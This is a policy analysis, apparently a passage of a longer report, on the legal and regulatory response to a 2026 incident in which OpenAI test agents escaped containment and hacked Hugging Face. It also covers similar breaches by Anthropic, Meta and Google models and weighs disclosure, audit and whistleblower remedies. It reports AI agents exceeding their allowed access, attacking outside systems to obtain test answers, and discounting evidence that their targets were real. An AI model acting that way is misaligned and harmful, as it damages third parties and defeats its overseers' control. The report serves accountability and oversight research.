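The European fine is by far the largest in proportion to the company. A fine of 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. But the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing on a model before it reaches the market.

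US securities law protects people who buy shares, so it requires a company to tell investors about a danger but not to reduce the danger to anyone else. Listed companies must generally report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. OpenAI isn't listed, but it still must not mislead investors who buy its shares privately.

### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

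In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no sign that they had reached its other customer-facing models or applications.

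Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion into the company's systems by an autonomous AI system. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI and California give different accounts of how OpenAI found out about the incident. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally." California's Attorney General states in a complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored warning signs for weeks. The two accounts are compatible if the security team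 saw something odd on its own network but didn't realize that the agents had reached another company. OpenAI's internal records would show whether that is what happened.

Journalists pressed for details and got few. At a media event on July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions because the investigation was ongoing, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million in computing to help build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Within days, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. A company has good reasons not to publish before it knows what happened, but for five weeks the fullest public account came from the victim, Hugging Face, until OpenAI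 released its own report on August 26.

OpenAI also invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. Invited reviewers can find things the company missed, but they see only what the company shows them. By early October, OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One said they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. That may be true, since records of an attack can help other attackers. But the dismissals could make remaining staff more cautious about sharing even what reviewers need to know.

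### What the investigations have produced

California's AI safety law, SB 53, played almost no part. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom's office responded to criticism by pointing out that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new AI safety plans that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

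The state attorneys general had to rely on older, more general laws. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter carries no penalty, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving it is in a much worse position in court. The coalition didn't have all its facts right. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says the model was a research prototype it never meant to release.

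California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses the company of testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed, and of misleading the public about its precautions. He brought the claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

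During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Investigators had asked for details of all of them, and the complaint says OpenAI sent blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had dealt constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had tested either side's account.

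The possible penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the public benefit corporation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000. OpenAI takes in that much in a little over five minutes, at its rate of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If each misled customer counted separately, the total could run into billions. Bonta has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Those orders could matter more than the fines because they could affect how OpenAI runs its tests.

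The FTC opened its own investigation in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for records on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the agency also planned to make executives testify. But its authority covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and Hugging Face was a bystander. The FTC therefore has a stronger case if it can show that the companies misled their customers about safety than if it can show only that their models attacked third parties.

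States have moved faster over harm to consumers. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, before the break-in, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and New York had demanded records on advertising, user data and the treatment of minors. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to its chatbots. An injured user can complain to an attorney general, but the owner of a hacked website may not know that an AI company was involved.

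Attorneys general also choose which cases to pursue. In May, a coalition of more than 50 organizations asked Bonta to reopen his 2025 agreement with OpenAI, citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The agreement gives the public no right to enforce it.

### Incidents that took longer to surface

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australia's government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

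Hugging Face's security team noticed the intruders, published what it knew and forced the question of who was responsible. The government didn't learn of the Medicare breach for about three months. If OpenAI knew in June, its main failure was staying silent, and a legal duty to notify victims would have helped. If it found out only when it searched its records later, its main failure was poor monitoring, since it couldn't have reported the breach before noticing it.

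The search through those records turned up many more cases. By September 30, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations of misbehavior by its models. Other cases became public without OpenAI's help. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied the company to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

Other AI companies had similar incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed both the error and the models' behavior, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies'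 systems during tests. SB 53 did not require Anthropic or Meta to report their incidents either.

The totals don't show which company is safest, because OpenAI gave its figure of more than 80 to investigators with subpoena power, while Anthropic chose what to publish. Each company also decides what counts as an incident. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so it may have checked its records because of what had happened to OpenAI. That would be responsible, but it would also mean the public learned of Anthropic's incidents partly because Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents.

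In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems and announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix such incidents. An executive order or instruction of this kind can take effect much faster than a statute, but the current administration or the next one can drop it.

### What outside scorecards measure

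Researchers and advocacy groups also grade the companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 developers out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclosed, such as where training data came from or how people use the model. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may reflect new and harder questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index comes mainly from Stanford University, whose AI institute accepts corporate donations.

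The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 grades conduct as well as disclosure. A panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got some form of D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. The institute campaigns for much stricter regulation, and its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and his company xAI still got a D. Letter grades depend heavily on the panel's view of what a company should do, so they are less objective than a count of disclosures.

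Researchers can check voluntary promises more directly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the safety commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for what companies had made public, so a zero may mean that a company has weak security or that it keeps its security measures secret.

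OpenAI received the top score, 83%, for keeping its promises, but within a year it had lost control of its models dozens of times. A scorecard built from public documents measures how well a company documents its safety work. It doesn't measure what happens in a test environment.

Public documents can still reveal a broken promise. In the safety framework that SB 53 requires, published in May 2026, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers for the next three major releases and alleged at least three violations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the same models under its older framework, but the Midas Project says that framework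 has no category for loss of control. It is easy to verify that the tiers are missing, but only the attorney general can go to court over whether this breaks the law. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

### Remedies and their costs

The Medicare case was delayed because outsiders didn't know there was anything to ask about, a problem that better incident reports would solve. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. If, for example, one loss of control in a hundred injures someone, a regulator who hears only about injuries has a 45% chance of hearing about none of the first 80.

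Companies can reasonably object that a broad duty would bury regulators in trivial reports and that published details could help attackers. California already exempts reports from its public records law, although the state may share them with legislators and other agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its yearly summary, due from 2027, will be anonymous (CalMatters, 2025). Confidential reports inform the regulator, but customers still can't tell which company had the accidents. Naming the company after it has fixed the weakness would inform customers too.

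The same secrecy covers the risk that caused the Hugging Face break-in. Every three months by default, large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules in the September 2025 cuts. The state may have known more than the public about the danger of OpenAI's internal models, if OpenAI identified it in its assessment.

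Independent audits would test whether such reports are true. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the task to journalists, whistleblowers and an attorney general who becomes suspicious. An auditor could have asked about the missing risk tiers before OpenAI released the first model. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's restraint, arguing that researchers still lack agreed standards for dangerous behavior and that disclosure should come first. That is a strong objection to having auditors certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to having them check whether a company kept its written promises.

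Auditors also need independence. In late September 2026, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would accept independent audits, but the agreement isn't binding, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta circulated the first draft, according to reports that Duball cites. Qualified people are scarce and often move between AI companies and the groups that oversee them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how California should check companies' claims under SB 53. By the time it came out in November, one of its 13 authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked for Anthropic, another worked for the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser to the project had joined OpenAI. The report discloses all these moves, and nothing suggests that they affected it. But a state that wants its own experts has to compete with the salaries at the companies they inspect.

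Whistleblower protection covers facts that a company hides from both auditors and the public. SB 53 protects only certain employees and no contractors. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes made the law's protections weaker than they appear. The law protects reports to officials and to responsible people inside the company, so the three employees whom OpenAI fired would probably get little help from it if they spoke only to private evaluators. Companies fear that a broader right would cover leaks of trade secrets or dangerous technical details. A state office that can receive such information securely would address most of that concern and could also serve contractors.

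Liability would impose a consequence that companies often don't face now, but it works badly when most incidents stay secret. If a third of incidents come to light, roughly the share of OpenAI's that are public, a company that pays exactly for the harm in those cases covers only a third of the total harm. To give it the right incentive, courts would have to triple the payment, or regulators would have to find the other incidents. Victims may also prefer not to sue. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its cybersecurity models. A public enforcer such as Bonta can act even when the victim has business reasons not to.

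Bonta's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own safety promises as evidence of deception. Companies can lower their risk of similar claims by promising less, so future safety frameworks may contain fewer promises unless the law sets a minimum.

Public compute, meaning chips and data centers that governments provide to researchers, would help outsiders study AI without asking a company for resources. It would reduce the dependence on industry seen in publication records, especially in fields such as medicine that companies neglect. But it is expensive, and much of the money would go to Nvidia and the cloud companies. It would not have revealed the Medicare breach, because computing power does not give outsiders access to OpenAI's logs.

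Requiring researchers to disclose their funding would close a smaller gap with very little effort or expense. Legislators and readers often can't see who paid for the research they rely on, as the undisclosed company ties in social media research showed. Experiments suggest that people sometimes ignore a disclosure and sometimes distrust sound work because of it, so the rule would give people more information but might not improve their judgment. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* put asterisks beside the names of contributors who had changed employers. A conference or legislative committee could require similar notes for company grants, shares and job offers.
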